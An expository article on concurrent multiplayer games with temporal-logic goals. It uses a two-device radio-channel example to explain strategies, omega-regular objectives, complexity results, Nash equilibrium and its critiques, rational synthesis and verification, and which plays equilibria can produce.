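# Nash equilibrium and its alternatives in concurrent games with temporal-logic objectives

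## Games where several players move at once and pursue temporal-logic goals

A concurrent game is a mathematical model of several agents who act simultaneously and forever on a shared system with finitely many states. In each state, every player picks an action, and the actions together determine the next state. Each player has a goal about the whole infinite sequence of states, such as "my messages keep getting through" or "the two robots never collide". Designers can write these goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Computer scientists use these games to design and check reactive systems, which must keep responding to their surroundings and have no natural end. Bruyère's *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs* gives engine controllers, autopilots and medical devices as examples.

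The oldest version of the model has two players, a system and its environment, and treats the environment as an enemy. Brice (2026) explains in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* that this abstraction is useful when the environment is merely unpredictable but fits badly when it consists of several agents with their own goals. An agent with her own goal does not obstruct others just to harm them. In such cases, researchers look for equilibria, above all the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Its many alternatives use the same underlying model.

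### States, moves and strategies

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) defines a game by the players' preferences and five other components: a finite set of states, a finite set of players, a finite set of actions, a function Mov that lists the actions available to each player in each state, and a transition table Tab. In a state s, all players choose simultaneously, each player i picking an action from Mov(s, i). Their choices together form a move m, which determines the next state, Tab(s, m), without any element of chance.

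A small example will recur throughout. In the channel game, two devices share a radio channel that can carry one message at a time. There are three states, s0, s1 and s2, and in every state each device can Send or Wait. The table is the same in all three states:

| Device 1 | Device 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Send | Wait | s1 |
| Wait | Send | s2 |
| Send | Send | s0 |
| Wait | Wait | s0 |

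State s1 means that device 1 has just delivered a message, s2 that device 2 has, and s0 that neither has, because of a collision or silence. The game starts in s0. Device i wants to keep delivering messages forever, so its goal is for the game to visit s_i infinitely often. Bouyer and colleagues describe a similar game that, unlike the channel game, is finite and limits energy: each of two users has enough for one attempt, and the states record the energy left and the messages delivered.

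A play is an infinite sequence of states that the table permits, and a history is a finite prefix of a play. A pure strategy for player i is a function σ_i that assigns to every history h one action from Mov(last(h), i), where last(h) is the last state of h. Randomised strategies, which fix only the probabilities of actions, come later. Bruyère calls a strategy memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and finite-memory if a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, can carry it out.

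A strategy profile gives one strategy to each player. From a given starting state, a profile determines a single infinite play, called its outcome. The players' first actions determine the second state, the resulting history determines their next actions, and so on. The payoff vector lists a 1 for each player whose goal the outcome meets and a 0 for each of the others. If player i deviates, she replaces σ_i with another strategy σ′_i while the other players keep theirs, and the new profile (σ_−i, σ′_i) has its own outcome.

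In this definition, histories contain states but not actions. Bouyer and colleagues leave out actions because players in a distributed system can see only the effects of what others do. The restriction makes no difference in the channel game, since a device that sent and then finds itself in s0 can infer that the other sent too. With three devices, it could no longer tell which of the others sent.

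A turn-based game, such as chess, is the special case in which at most one player has more than one action available in each state. Much of the theory concerns turn-based games because they are better behaved, but they cannot model every system. Bouyer and colleagues give the example of timed games, in which every player proposes a delay and an action, and the player with the shortest delay decides the next step. A turn-based game cannot model this because nobody knows in advance whose turn it is. The other standard motivation is distributed systems, whose components act without waiting for each other. The channel game is an example, since if device 2 could see device 1's choice before making its own, it could always choose whether to cause a collision.

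Writing a concurrent game down can take a lot of room. An explicit table has size

|Tab| = Σ_s Π_i |Mov(s, i)| · ⌈log₂ |States|⌉,

that is, one entry for every state and every joint move, each entry long enough to name a state. For two devices this comes to 3 · 4 · 2 = 24 bits. For ten devices under the same rules there are 11 states and 1,024 joint moves, so 45,056 bits; for thirty devices the figure is about 166 billion. Bouyer and colleagues keep the explicit table all the same, partly because it makes their results comparable with earlier ones and partly because no encoding avoids the explosion for every game. An algorithm that is fast in the size of the table can therefore be hopeless in the number of players.

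### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, builds formulas from basic facts about the current state with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that refer to the future. The two that matter most are F ("eventually") and G ("always"). At a given moment of a play, Fφ holds if φ holds then or at some later moment, and Gφ holds if φ holds then and at every later moment. A play satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first state. Three examples:

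- G ¬collision, read "always, no collision".
- G (request → F grant), read "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant".
- G F s1, read "always, eventually s1". At every moment a visit to s1 still lies ahead, or is happening, so the play visits s1 infinitely often. This is device 1's goal in the channel game.

F G s1 ("eventually always s1") is stronger than G F s1 because it requires the play to stay in s1 forever from some point on.

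LTL cannot express the condition "the light is on at every even-numbered moment", with no demand on the odd ones, although a simple finite automaton can check it. The omega-regular objectives are the sets of plays that finite automata on infinite sequences can recognise, and they include everything LTL can express.

Bhaduri and others classify omega-regular objectives by the form of the winning condition. Let Occ(ρ) be the set of states that occur in a play ρ, and Inf(ρ) the set of states that occur infinitely often. The definitions below of reachability, safety, Büchi, co-Büchi, parity and Muller objectives follow Bhaduri (2025), *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*. The definitions of Rabin and Streett objectives are standard.

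| Objective | The play ρ wins when | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Occ(ρ) contains a target state | The parcel arrives |
| Safety | Occ(ρ) contains no unsafe state | The train never passes a red signal |
| Büchi | Inf(ρ) contains an accepting state | The rubbish lorry keeps coming back |
| Co-Büchi | Inf(ρ) contains no rejecting state | The new printer jams a few times, then never again |
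| Parity | every state has a number, its priority, and the smallest priority in Inf(ρ) is even | Breakdown of the heating is 1, a warm flat 2, a cold flat 3: breakdowns must stop and warm days must keep coming |
| Rabin | for at least one pair (E, F) of state sets, ρ visits F infinitely often and E only finitely often | On the bus route or on the train route, cancellations end and arrivals go on |
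| Streett | for every pair (E, F), if ρ visits F infinitely often, it visits E infinitely often too | Every patient who keeps calling the surgery keeps getting appointments |
| Muller | the set of colours that recur for ever is on an approved list | The dishes that keep returning to the canteen menu are exactly fish and soup, or exactly rice and soup |

Several of these are special cases of others. A Büchi objective is a parity objective with priority 0 on the accepting states and 1 elsewhere; for co-Büchi, put 1 on the rejecting states and 2 elsewhere. Streett is the exact opposite of Rabin for the same pairs. (Some writers let the largest recurring priority decide a parity game. The difference is only one of numbering.)

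*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) calls parity objectives a canonical representation of omega-regular objectives, because a widely used construction turns LTL goals into parity goals. The first step is to translate the LTL formula into a deterministic parity automaton. This machine reads the play state by state, moves through its own internal states, and accepts if the smallest priority it meets infinitely often is even. The second step is to run the game and the automaton side by side. Each state of the combined game is a pair (game state, automaton state) and has the priority of the automaton state. The player meets her LTL goal in the original game exactly when she meets the parity goal in the combined one. The combined game can be very large, since the automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula.

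Bruyère calls a payoff prefix-independent if putting any finite history in front of a play leaves the payoff unchanged, a property that will matter for deviations. Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, Rabin, Streett and Muller objectives are all prefix-independent because they depend only on what recurs forever. Reachability and safety are not, since one visit to the target permanently satisfies a reachability objective and one red signal permanently violates a safety objective. Some LTL formulas are prefix-independent, such as G F s1, but G (request → F grant) is not. A play with no requests or grants satisfies it, but putting a single request in front of that play violates it. The product construction keeps this dependence on history but records what matters in the machine state, which is part of the combined game's current state.

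### Winning against everybody

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins a play exactly when the other loses it. Automatic controller synthesis starts from this case. The system's goal is to meet its specification, the environment's goal is to break it, and a strategy that wins against every behaviour of the environment is a correct controller. With more players, the same idea applies to any one of them if we treat the others as a hostile team. A winning strategy for player i meets her objective whatever the others do, and her winning region is the set of states from which she has a winning strategy.

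For reachability, one can compute player i's winning region with a simple loop. Let Pre_i(X) be the set of states in which player i has some action that leads into X whatever the others do. The loop starts with the target set and repeatedly adds Pre_i of the current set until nothing new appears, which takes at most as many rounds as there are states. From any state in the final set, player i can force the play one round closer to the target at each step. If the play is outside the set, then whatever action she chooses, the others have actions that keep it outside. Büchi and parity objectives need nested versions of the same loop.

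That last step shows that the others can defeat any particular strategy of hers, not that they have one strategy that defeats all of them. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment, and the first wins if the sides match. If the first player's choice is fixed, the second can win by showing the other side, and if the second player's choice is fixed, the first can win by matching it. Neither has a pure winning strategy. This is possible because the players move simultaneously. In a turn-based zero-sum game with omega-regular objectives, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy from each state.

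In the channel game, Pre_1(X) is empty for X = {s1}. If device 1 sends, device 2 can send as well, and the next state is s0; if device 1 waits, the next state is s0 or s2. Device 1 therefore cannot force even one delivery, let alone infinitely many. Device 2 can block every strategy of device 1 by always sending, and by symmetry device 1 can do the same to device 2. Both winning regions are empty, although both devices could succeed by taking turns. Bhaduri remarks that winning strategies are too restrictive and seldom exist when players have their own goals. This is true of the channel game because a winning strategy must work even against an opponent that gives up its own messages to block the other device's.

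### How hard is hard

To compare methods, researchers sort decision problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the input length n grows.

- P contains the problems that a computer can decide in time bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n².
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard it may be to find one.
- PSPACE contains those that need only polynomial memory, with no limit on time.
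- EXPTIME contains those that take time at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in n.
- 2EXPTIME allows one more exponential, 2 to the power 2 to the power of a polynomial.

Each class contains the one before it, and P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, which is provably smaller than 2EXPTIME. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Two other classes also appear in this field. The class coNP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. The other contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with a single batch of questions to a hypothetical solver for NP problems.

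The complexity of deciding whether a player wins a zero-sum game from a given state depends on the objective. Bouyer and colleagues list the problem as P-complete for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, NP-complete for Rabin, coNP-complete for Streett and PSPACE-complete for Muller. For LTL objectives it is 2EXPTIME-complete, and the upper bound comes from building an automaton doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

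Parity objectives were harder to classify. In 2015 Bouyer and colleagues could place the problem only in a class inside both NP and coNP, and in 2017 Calude and colleagues found an algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time, just above polynomial. In October 2026, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* still listed a polynomial-time algorithm as a longstanding open problem. It also noted that a fast algorithm for discounted-sum games, in which players collect rewards that shrink by a constant factor each round, would give a fast algorithm for parity games, by a reduction that Jurdziński published in 1998.

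Priorities can be converted into rewards. With N states and priorities up to d, give a state of priority p the reward (−1)^p · N^(d−p). On any cycle that visits no state twice, the smallest priority then outweighs all the others together, so the average reward is positive exactly when that priority is even. Discounting preserves this property if the discount factor is close enough to 1. However, the factor may need to be exponentially close to 1, and earlier algorithms slowed down as it approached 1.

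*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, November 2026) gives a method that solves discounted games without chance moves in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the graph, whatever the rewards and however close the discount factor is to 1. Together with Jurdziński's reduction, this puts parity games in P. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists, among the same month's results, a polynomial-time algorithm for the wider class of zero-sum games with perfect information and chance moves.

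The gain carries over to concurrent games with pure strategies. A winning strategy for player i must beat every reply, so we can let her announce her action first and the others respond. The result is a turn-based game only modestly larger than the original table.

### Four ways to share the channel

We can learn nothing more about the channel game from winning regions, so we now compare profiles. We will test every notion of equilibrium that follows on four of them.

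| Profile | Device 1 | Device 2 | Outcome | Payoff vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always sends | always sends | s0 s0 s0 s0 … | (0, 0) |
| B | always sends | always waits | s0 s1 s1 s1 … | (1, 0) |
| C | sends in odd rounds, waits in even ones | waits in odd rounds, sends in even ones | s0 s1 s2 s1 s2 … | (1, 1) |
| D | as in C, but sends for ever after any wrong state | as in C, but sends for ever after any wrong state | s0 s1 s2 s1 s2 … | (1, 1) |

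The strategies in A and B are memoryless. Those in C need one bit of memory to tell odd rounds from even ones, and they do not depend on the other device's moves. In D, a "wrong state" is any state that departs from the sequence s0 s1 s2 s1 s2 …, and each device needs one further memory state to record a departure. Each device detects every departure because exactly one of the four joint moves leads to the expected state in each round of the schedule.

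C and D have the same outcome and differ only after histories that do not occur in it. Suppose device 2 sends in the first round, when it should have waited. The messages collide and the game stays in s0. If both devices then follow C, device 2 delivers in the second round as planned and device 1 in the third, so the collision prevents one delivery. If they follow D, both send from the second round onwards, the game stays in s0 forever, and the payoff vector is (0, 0).

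## Why Nash equilibrium is the standard solution

A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can improve her payoff by deviating while all the others keep their strategies. In the games considered here a play either meets a player's objective or misses it, so a winner has nothing left to gain and only the losers need checking. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, write the condition for LTL goals. If player i has the goal φ_i, the profile σ is a Nash equilibrium when, for every player i and every strategy σ′_i that she might adopt instead,

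outcome(σ_−i, σ′_i) satisfies φ_i ⇒ outcome(σ) satisfies φ_i.

In a Nash equilibrium, any player who could win by changing only her own strategy is already winning. Any profile in which every player wins is therefore an equilibrium.

All four profiles of the channel game are Nash equilibria. In C and D, both devices deliver forever, so neither can gain by deviating. In A, both devices always send, so each blocks every strategy of the other and neither can turn its loss into a win. In B, only device 2 loses, and it cannot win by deviating because device 1 always sends. B with the devices swapped is also an equilibrium, so each of the payoff vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) belongs to some equilibrium.

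If both devices send in odd rounds and wait in even ones, they collide every time they send, and the game never leaves s0. Device 1 could win by sending in even rounds instead, when the channel is free, so this profile is not an equilibrium.

### From an enemy to agents with goals

Nash equilibrium entered the field through program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from its specification. Alonzo Church posed the problem, and Pnueli and Rosner gave it its modern form for LTL in the late 1980s. The program has to meet its specification whatever the environment does, as in the zero-sum games of the previous section. Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues call this fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction" in *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015). They say it is popular because it is simple and sound, meaning that a strategy that wins against an enemy also wins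 against an environment with any other aim. But it makes many reasonable specifications unrealisable, so no program meets them. For example, "device 1 keeps delivering" is unrealisable because a hostile device 2 can block every message.

An older fix weakens the specification so that the program needs to reach its goal only in plays where the environment reaches its own. For device 1 the specification becomes G F s2 → G F s1. Device 1 can satisfy this by sending in every round, because device 2 then never delivers and the implication holds whether or not any of device 1's messages get through. Brenguier and colleagues show the same flaw in a small game where the system "wins" by moving into a dead end that is useless to both sides.

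Fisman and colleagues instead gave the environment goals. In their example, two agents in a network each decide in every round whether to upload and whether to download. Agent i wants infinitely many rounds in which it tries to download while the other uploads, or G F (d_i ∧ u_1−i). Agent 0 cannot guarantee this against a hostile agent 1, which would never upload. But suppose agent 0 announces a tit-for-tat strategy, in which it uploads in the first round and then copies whatever agent 1 did in the previous round. Agent 1 now receives infinitely many uploads only if it makes infinitely many, and then agent 0 can download infinitely often too. Both agents playing tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium. Device 1's strategy in profile D works the same way, since device 2 can deliver forever against it only by keeping to the schedule.

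From this idea they defined rational synthesis. The input is a goal φ_0 for the system and goals φ_1, …, φ_n for the agents around it. The output is a profile (π_0, π_1, …, π_n) with two properties:

- its outcome satisfies φ_0;
- π_1, …, π_n form an equilibrium among the agents, given that the system keeps to π_0.

The system needs no incentive to follow π_0, because its designers control it. Nash equilibrium is one of three notions that Fisman and colleagues allow in the second condition. Chatterjee and Henzinger had already added goals for the environment to LTL synthesis, but only for three players, one of them a scheduler. Ummels had studied infinite games with many players who take turns. The contribution of *Rational Synthesis* was to treat any number of agents, moving simultaneously, with arbitrary LTL goals.

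The usual way to verify an existing system is model checking, which determines whether a temporal-logic formula holds on the possible runs of a finite model of the system. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, argue that this is the wrong question for multi-agent systems, in which software agents act for different owners. Each agent has its own specification, so there is no single one for the system, and some runs that are possible in principle will never occur because they would require an agent to act against its own goal. In their example, eBay auctions end at a fixed time, so bidders wait until the last moment to bid, and an analyst who ignores what bidders want will not predict this. The paper therefore proposes checking the formula only on runs that a Nash equilibrium can produce.

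Wooldridge and colleagues tested a prototype tool on the two-agent network, with the extra rule that an agent cannot upload and download in the same round. If the agents alternate between uploading together and downloading together, neither ever receives anything, and either could do better by shifting its schedule by one round. If both always download, they also receive nothing, but this profile is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by starting to upload on its own. They also say, mistakenly, that every equilibrium of the game has either no winner or two. If agent 0 always downloads and agent 1 always uploads, agent 0 succeeds, and agent 1 cannot succeed whatever it does because its partner never uploads. This profile, the counterpart of profile B, is therefore an equilibrium with one winner.

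### The case for Nash equilibrium

The argument that these authors share has three premises.

1. Each player has an objective of her own.
2. The analyst and the players know these objectives.
3. Players will keep to a proposed profile if none of them gains by leaving it alone.

If all three hold, a Nash equilibrium is a profile that one can propose to the players and expect to see.

Few dispute that players have their own objectives. Brice gives the example of an electricity grid, where consumers dislike power cuts and companies that run private dams lose money when they sell too little. A protocol for the grid must therefore not give any company a reason to start its turbines without being asked.

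Knowing the objectives is harder. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) argue in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* that it is still easier than modelling behaviour, since we may be able to say what a human or a complex robot is trying to achieve even when we cannot model how it will behave. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which the obvious objective is right for most users but wrong for those who kept the system going. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, a user who wants only to download has no reason to share, and almost 70 percent of users shared nothing. Yet the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, and Halpern suggests that these people may have enjoyed being the ones who provide the music.

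Halpern also doubts that players always know the game. In a large internet auction, a bidder may be unaware of some other bidders or possible moves. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) addresses this by giving each player a strategy for each game she might take to be the real one, and an equilibrium of this extended kind always exists. The assumption that players know the game is safer for software agents, whose owners write the goals down as formulas, although an owner need not show the formula to anyone else.

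Most of the trouble lies in premise 3.

A Nash equilibrium gives a player reason to keep her strategy only if she expects the others to keep theirs. Halpern asks how players of a game that takes place only once could get correct beliefs about one another. Fisman and colleagues answer that somebody publishes the profile. When an engineering association such as the IEEE issues a communication standard, a programmer who implements it assumes that her program will meet others that implement it too. If the standard is a Nash equilibrium, she has no incentive to write anything else. This is a good answer for the channel game, where C could well be such a standard. It is weaker when a designer has no way to suggest strategies to the environment, a case that Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016) point out in *Synthesis with rational environments*.

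Even a published standard can be implemented incorrectly. C tolerates a stray message and D does not, yet both are equilibria. The definition covers only deliberate changes by one player who hopes to gain, so it gives no reason to prefer C.

Sometimes a profile is an equilibrium only because of what a player would do after a deviation. In an example from Brice, two people may sign a document, one after the other, and both earn money if and only if both sign. "Neither ever signs" is a Nash equilibrium, but only because the second person is assumed to refuse even after the first has signed, against her own interest. One defence of such equilibria, which appears in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, is that the player chooses a computer program to play for him and then leaves, so he cannot reconsider the threat. This describes a device with fixed firmware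 rather well, but it is a bad description of a person deciding whether to sign.

Nash equilibrium does not rule out profitable joint deviations. In profile A both devices fail forever, though both would succeed if they switched to C together. Neither gains by switching alone. If only device 1 adopts its half of C, device 2 delivers in every even round and device 1 still never does. The usual reply is that Nash equilibrium is meant for players who cannot make binding agreements. This reply is hard to reconcile with the defence of Nash equilibrium that appeals to published standards, because if a committee can bring all the manufacturers to one profile, two or three of them can presumably coordinate on their own.

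**Indifference.** Device 2 loses in B whether it sends or waits, so it has no reason to wait. If it sends, it blocks device 1 without being worse off, and B turns into A. Kupferman and colleagues make the general point that, with win-or-lose payoffs, agents whose objectives fail have no incentive to follow any strategy. Winners can be indifferent too. If device 1 departs from C by also sending in the even rounds, it still delivers in every odd round, but device 2 never delivers.

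Kupferman and colleagues respond with finer payoffs. They give each agent several LTL formulas and a function that maps the pattern of satisfied formulas to a whole number. Suppose each device earns 2 for delivering forever, 1 for failing but eventually no longer sending, which saves its battery, and 0 otherwise. (The states would then have to record who sent.) In B, device 2 now strictly prefers to wait, and A is no longer an equilibrium because either device would raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by giving up.

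Nash equilibrium ignores the effort of finding a better strategy. Halpern gives the example of a one-player game in which you win ten dollars for saying correctly whether a very long number is prime, lose ten for a wrong answer, and get one dollar for not answering. The only Nash equilibrium is to answer correctly, but most people would take the dollar. For the games here, ignoring this effort errs on the safe side, because a player who cannot work out a profitable deviation will keep her strategy. Halpern also counts the effort of searching among the reasons why people follow recommended strategies.

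Halpern also criticises what Nash equilibrium predicts in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Neither player has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so the same holds for the round before it, and so on back to the first. Yet people do cooperate in such games, and they do better than if they had always defected. A game that runs forever has no last round, and profile D shows how a lasting threat can then support cooperation.

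The same freedom allows many other equilibria, and players who choose separately may choose different ones. For example, C and its mirror image, in which device 2 sends in the odd rounds, are both equilibria in which everybody wins. If device 1 follows C while device 2 follows the mirror image, they send together and wait together, which is the failing profile from the start of this section. The answer in the literature is again that somebody outside the game selects the profile. If nobody can, an analyst has to consider all the equilibria.

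Most of these objections concern the step from "this profile is a Nash equilibrium" to "the players will keep to it". They leave the converse largely intact, because if a profile is not a Nash equilibrium, some player has a reason to deviate from it alone. Being a Nash equilibrium is therefore a minimum requirement for a lasting arrangement among self-interested players, which is a good reason to start from this concept. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, likewise call Nash equilibrium a "natural and appropriate starting point" and do not argue that it is the only notion that matters.

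### Three questions about a game

Wooldridge and colleagues turned the programme into four precise decision problems. We checked one of them, whether a given profile is an equilibrium, for A to D. The other three concern the game as a whole. Let φ be the formula G F s1 ∧ G F s2, which means that both devices deliver infinitely often.

| Problem | Question | Answer in the channel game |
|---|---|---|
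| Non-emptiness | Does the game have a Nash equilibrium? | Yes, for instance A |
| E-Nash | Does φ hold in the outcome of some Nash equilibrium? | Yes: C and D |
| A-Nash | Does φ hold in the outcome of every Nash equilibrium? | No: it fails in A and B |

Non-emptiness is E-Nash for a formula that is always true, and φ fails A-Nash exactly when its negation passes E-Nash. Someone writing a standard can choose the profile, so a yes to E-Nash means there is a schedule worth publishing. An engineer who has to connect devices from unknown manufacturers needs a yes to A-Nash, but in the channel game the answer is no. E-Nash can also be used to check whether a bad outcome is possible in equilibrium. For "no message ever gets through", the answer is yes because of profile A.

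If a game has no Nash equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is yes for every property. Take the game from the previous section in which two players each show one side of a coin and the first wins if the sides match. As a game on a graph, matching sides lead to a state m and different sides to a state d, and the play stays there. With pure strategies there is no equilibrium, since whoever loses would have won by showing the other side. The answer to A-Nash is therefore yes for both F m and F d, although no play satisfies both. The same problem arises when Brice and colleagues ask whether a fixed strategy of one player guarantees her goal against every rational response of the others, because any strategy passes if no rational response exists. They propose testing the strategy against responses that are as close to rational as the game permits. Turn-based games with omega-regular objectives always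 have a Nash equilibrium, so the problem does not arise there. In concurrent games, one should settle non-emptiness before relying on a yes to A-Nash.

Gutierrez and colleagues built the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), which answers all three questions for agents with LTL goals and can also construct the equilibrium strategies. The agents they have in mind are software such as voice assistants, automated traders and the control systems of self-driving cars. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes rational verification as asking whether a property holds on some or all equilibrium behaviours, and addresses the harder case where agents must first learn how their environment works.

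## Which plays a Nash equilibrium can produce

In the channel game, every payoff vector belongs to some equilibrium, and a little trial and error was enough to find these equilibria. Larger games need a test for whether a given play is the outcome of some pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. A play is such an outcome exactly when, for every player who loses on it and every way she could leave the play, the other players can still keep her from winning.

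Bouyer (2017), in *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*, divides the search for an equilibrium into three tasks: find a good play, detect any deviation and identify the deviator, and punish her, which here means only keeping her from winning. In turn-based games, identifying the deviator is trivial.

### Turn-based games

Let W_i be player i's winning region, and suppose for now that all objectives are prefix-independent, so that the early part of a play never affects who wins. As Ummels (2010), in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, proves, a play ρ of a finite turn-based game is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if, for every player i,

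ρ satisfies the objective of player i, or ρ never enters W_i.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that player i loses on ρ although ρ enters W_i at some state v. She can keep to her strategy until the play reaches v and then switch to a winning strategy. The winning strategy succeeds whatever the others do, and the history before v does not affect whether she wins, so the deviation is profitable and ρ is not an equilibrium outcome.

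To see that it is sufficient, take a play ρ that meets the condition and build an equilibrium around it. Everyone follows ρ as long as the play stays on it. If the play leaves ρ at a state v, everyone knows who is responsible, because only one player had a choice there. Call her i. The others now switch for good to a joint strategy that keeps i from winning. If i loses on ρ, such a strategy exists for two reasons:

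- The new state u lies outside W_i. Player i moved to u herself, so if she could win from u, she could also win from v, and v lies on ρ, which never enters W_i.
- From any state outside W_i, the others have a single joint strategy that defeats every strategy of player i, because in a turn-based zero-sum game exactly one side has a winning strategy from each state.

Player i therefore still loses after deviating. Ummels calls the other players' strategies "threat strategies" and takes the idea from the theory of repeated games.

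Brice's two signatories, who win only if both sign, make a quick test case. Once the first person has signed, the second can win by signing too, so this state lies in her winning region. There are three plays:

- Both sign. Both win, so this is an equilibrium outcome.
- The first refuses. Both lose, but the play enters neither winning region, so this is an equilibrium outcome too.
- The first signs and the second refuses. The second loses although the play has entered her winning region, so no equilibrium produces this play.

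Sometimes the condition excludes no plays, as in a turn-based channel game where device 2 sees device 1's choice in each round before making its own. Device 2 can spoil every message device 1 sends, and device 1 can block device 2 by always sending. Both winning regions are therefore empty, so every play is an equilibrium outcome, including one in which neither device ever sends.

The condition also gives a way to find an equilibrium with a particular payoff vector. We delete from the graph the winning region of every player who is supposed to lose, then look for a path from the starting state through the remaining graph that satisfies every intended winner's objective and no other player's. Once we know the winning regions, we can search for this path without considering strategies.

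Bruyère states the result for payoffs that can be any number. She assigns to each state v a requirement λ(v), the highest payoff that the player who moves at v can secure from there against all the others together. Under mild assumptions, a play is an equilibrium outcome if and only if, at every state on it, the player who moves there receives at least λ(v). In her example, player 2 first picks one of two branches. In the first, player 1 chooses between the payoffs (2, 2) and (0, 0). In the second, both choices give (1, 1). Player 2 can secure 1 by taking the second branch, so the requirement at the start is 1. This rules out (0, 0), while (2, 2) and (1, 1) are equilibrium payoffs.

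### Why a turn-based game always has an equilibrium

Every turn-based game with omega-regular objectives has a pure Nash equilibrium. To prove this, we first run a parity automaton for each player's objective alongside the game, as in the product construction for LTL. The combined game is still turn-based, and every player now has a parity objective. Any strategy in it translates back to the original game, because a player can run the automata on the history. This step also covers objectives that are not prefix-independent, such as reachability.

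In a parity game, each player i has a memoryless strategy τ_i that wins from every state of W_i. Let ρ be the play that results when every player i follows τ_i from the start. If ρ never enters W_i, it meets the condition for player i. If ρ does enter W_i, τ_i is winning from that point, so player i wins and the condition also holds. The condition therefore holds for every player, and ρ is an equilibrium outcome. In the equilibrium, each player i follows τ_i until someone deviates from ρ, and then helps to punish the deviator.

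The strategy τ_i must win from every state of W_i. Ummels found an error on this point in a 2004 proof by Chatterjee and others, although the theorem itself is correct. They had assumed that if each player has a strategy that is optimal from the starting state, adding threats turns these strategies into an equilibrium with the same payoff. In Ummels's counterexample, the first player can end the game with no winner or pass the move to the second player, who then chooses between the payoffs (1, 0) and (1, 1). The second player cannot force a win from the start, because the first might end the game, so all her strategies are optimal from there, including the one that picks (1, 0). But she can win once she has the move, so the play that ends in (1, 0) enters her winning region and she loses on it, which means no equilibrium has that payoff.

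### Where simultaneous moves break the proof

The coin game from the earlier sections, in which the first player wins in state m and the second in state d, is known as matching pennies. It has no pure equilibrium, so some step of the proof for turn-based games must fail for concurrent games.

The first player's winning region is {m}, the second player's is {d}, and the starting state belongs to neither. On the play that goes to m, the second player loses without ever entering her winning region, so the play meets the condition for turn-based games. Yet she can gain by showing the other side of her coin. No one can punish her for this, because the deviation takes her straight to d, where she has already won. Ummels contrasts this with a sequential version in which the second player sees the first player's coin before she chooses. She then has a winning strategy, which forms a pure equilibrium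 with either choice of the first player.

In a concurrent game, player i may have no winning strategy even though the other players have no joint strategy that defeats all of hers. We therefore need a second region besides W_i, the set of states from which player i has a winning strategy. Let K_i be the set of states from which the other players have one joint strategy that keeps player i from winning whatever she does. In a turn-based game, K_i consists of all the states outside W_i. In a concurrent game, some states can lie in neither set, as the start of matching pennies does for both players.

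Suppose for the moment that players see each other's actions. Then a play ρ is an equilibrium outcome if and only if some sequence of joint moves produces ρ and ensures that, whenever a loser i changes her action in one round, the next state is either the planned one or a state in K_i. The proof is the same as before, with K_i in place of the complement of W_i. In matching pennies, whichever state the players plan to reach, the loser can move to the other one and win, so no play meets this condition.

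Matching pennies still has no pure Nash equilibrium when it is repeated forever. Suppose the first player wins if the coins match infinitely often, and the second wins otherwise. Against a fixed pure strategy, a player can predict the opponent's next coin from the history and choose the winning response every round. The losing player could therefore have won by changing strategy.

Bouyer and colleagues attach matching pennies to the front of other games. They start with a zero-sum game G between A and B in which one of the two always has a winning strategy. Before G starts, A and B each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the play goes to a dead end in which B wins. If they differ, the players enter G, where A wins if she meets her objective and B can no longer win.

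If A has a winning strategy in G, there is no pure equilibrium, because A would leave the dead end for G, and B would leave G for the dead end. If A has no winning strategy, there is an equilibrium in which both players go to the dead end and B would play a strategy that defeats A if A entered G instead. Deciding whether a concurrent game has an equilibrium can therefore be as hard as solving a zero-sum game.

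The channel game does not have these problems. Each device can block the other by always sending, so K_1 and K_2 contain every state, and every play is an equilibrium outcome. For example, the play that stays in s0 forever results if both devices send in odd rounds and wait in even ones, but this profile is not an equilibrium. The same play results if both devices wait until one of them delivers a message, after which both send forever. This second profile is an equilibrium, because a device that deviates by sending delivers one message and then none.

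### Suspects

In Bouyer and colleagues' model, players see the states but not the actions, so when one of three or more players deviates, the others may not know whom to punish.

Bouyer and colleagues keep a list of suspects. Suppose the strategies prescribe the joint move m in state s and the next state turns out to be s′. A player is a suspect if she could have brought this about alone:

Susp((s, s′), m) = { i : Tab(s, m[i → a]) = s′ for some action a in Mov(s, i) },

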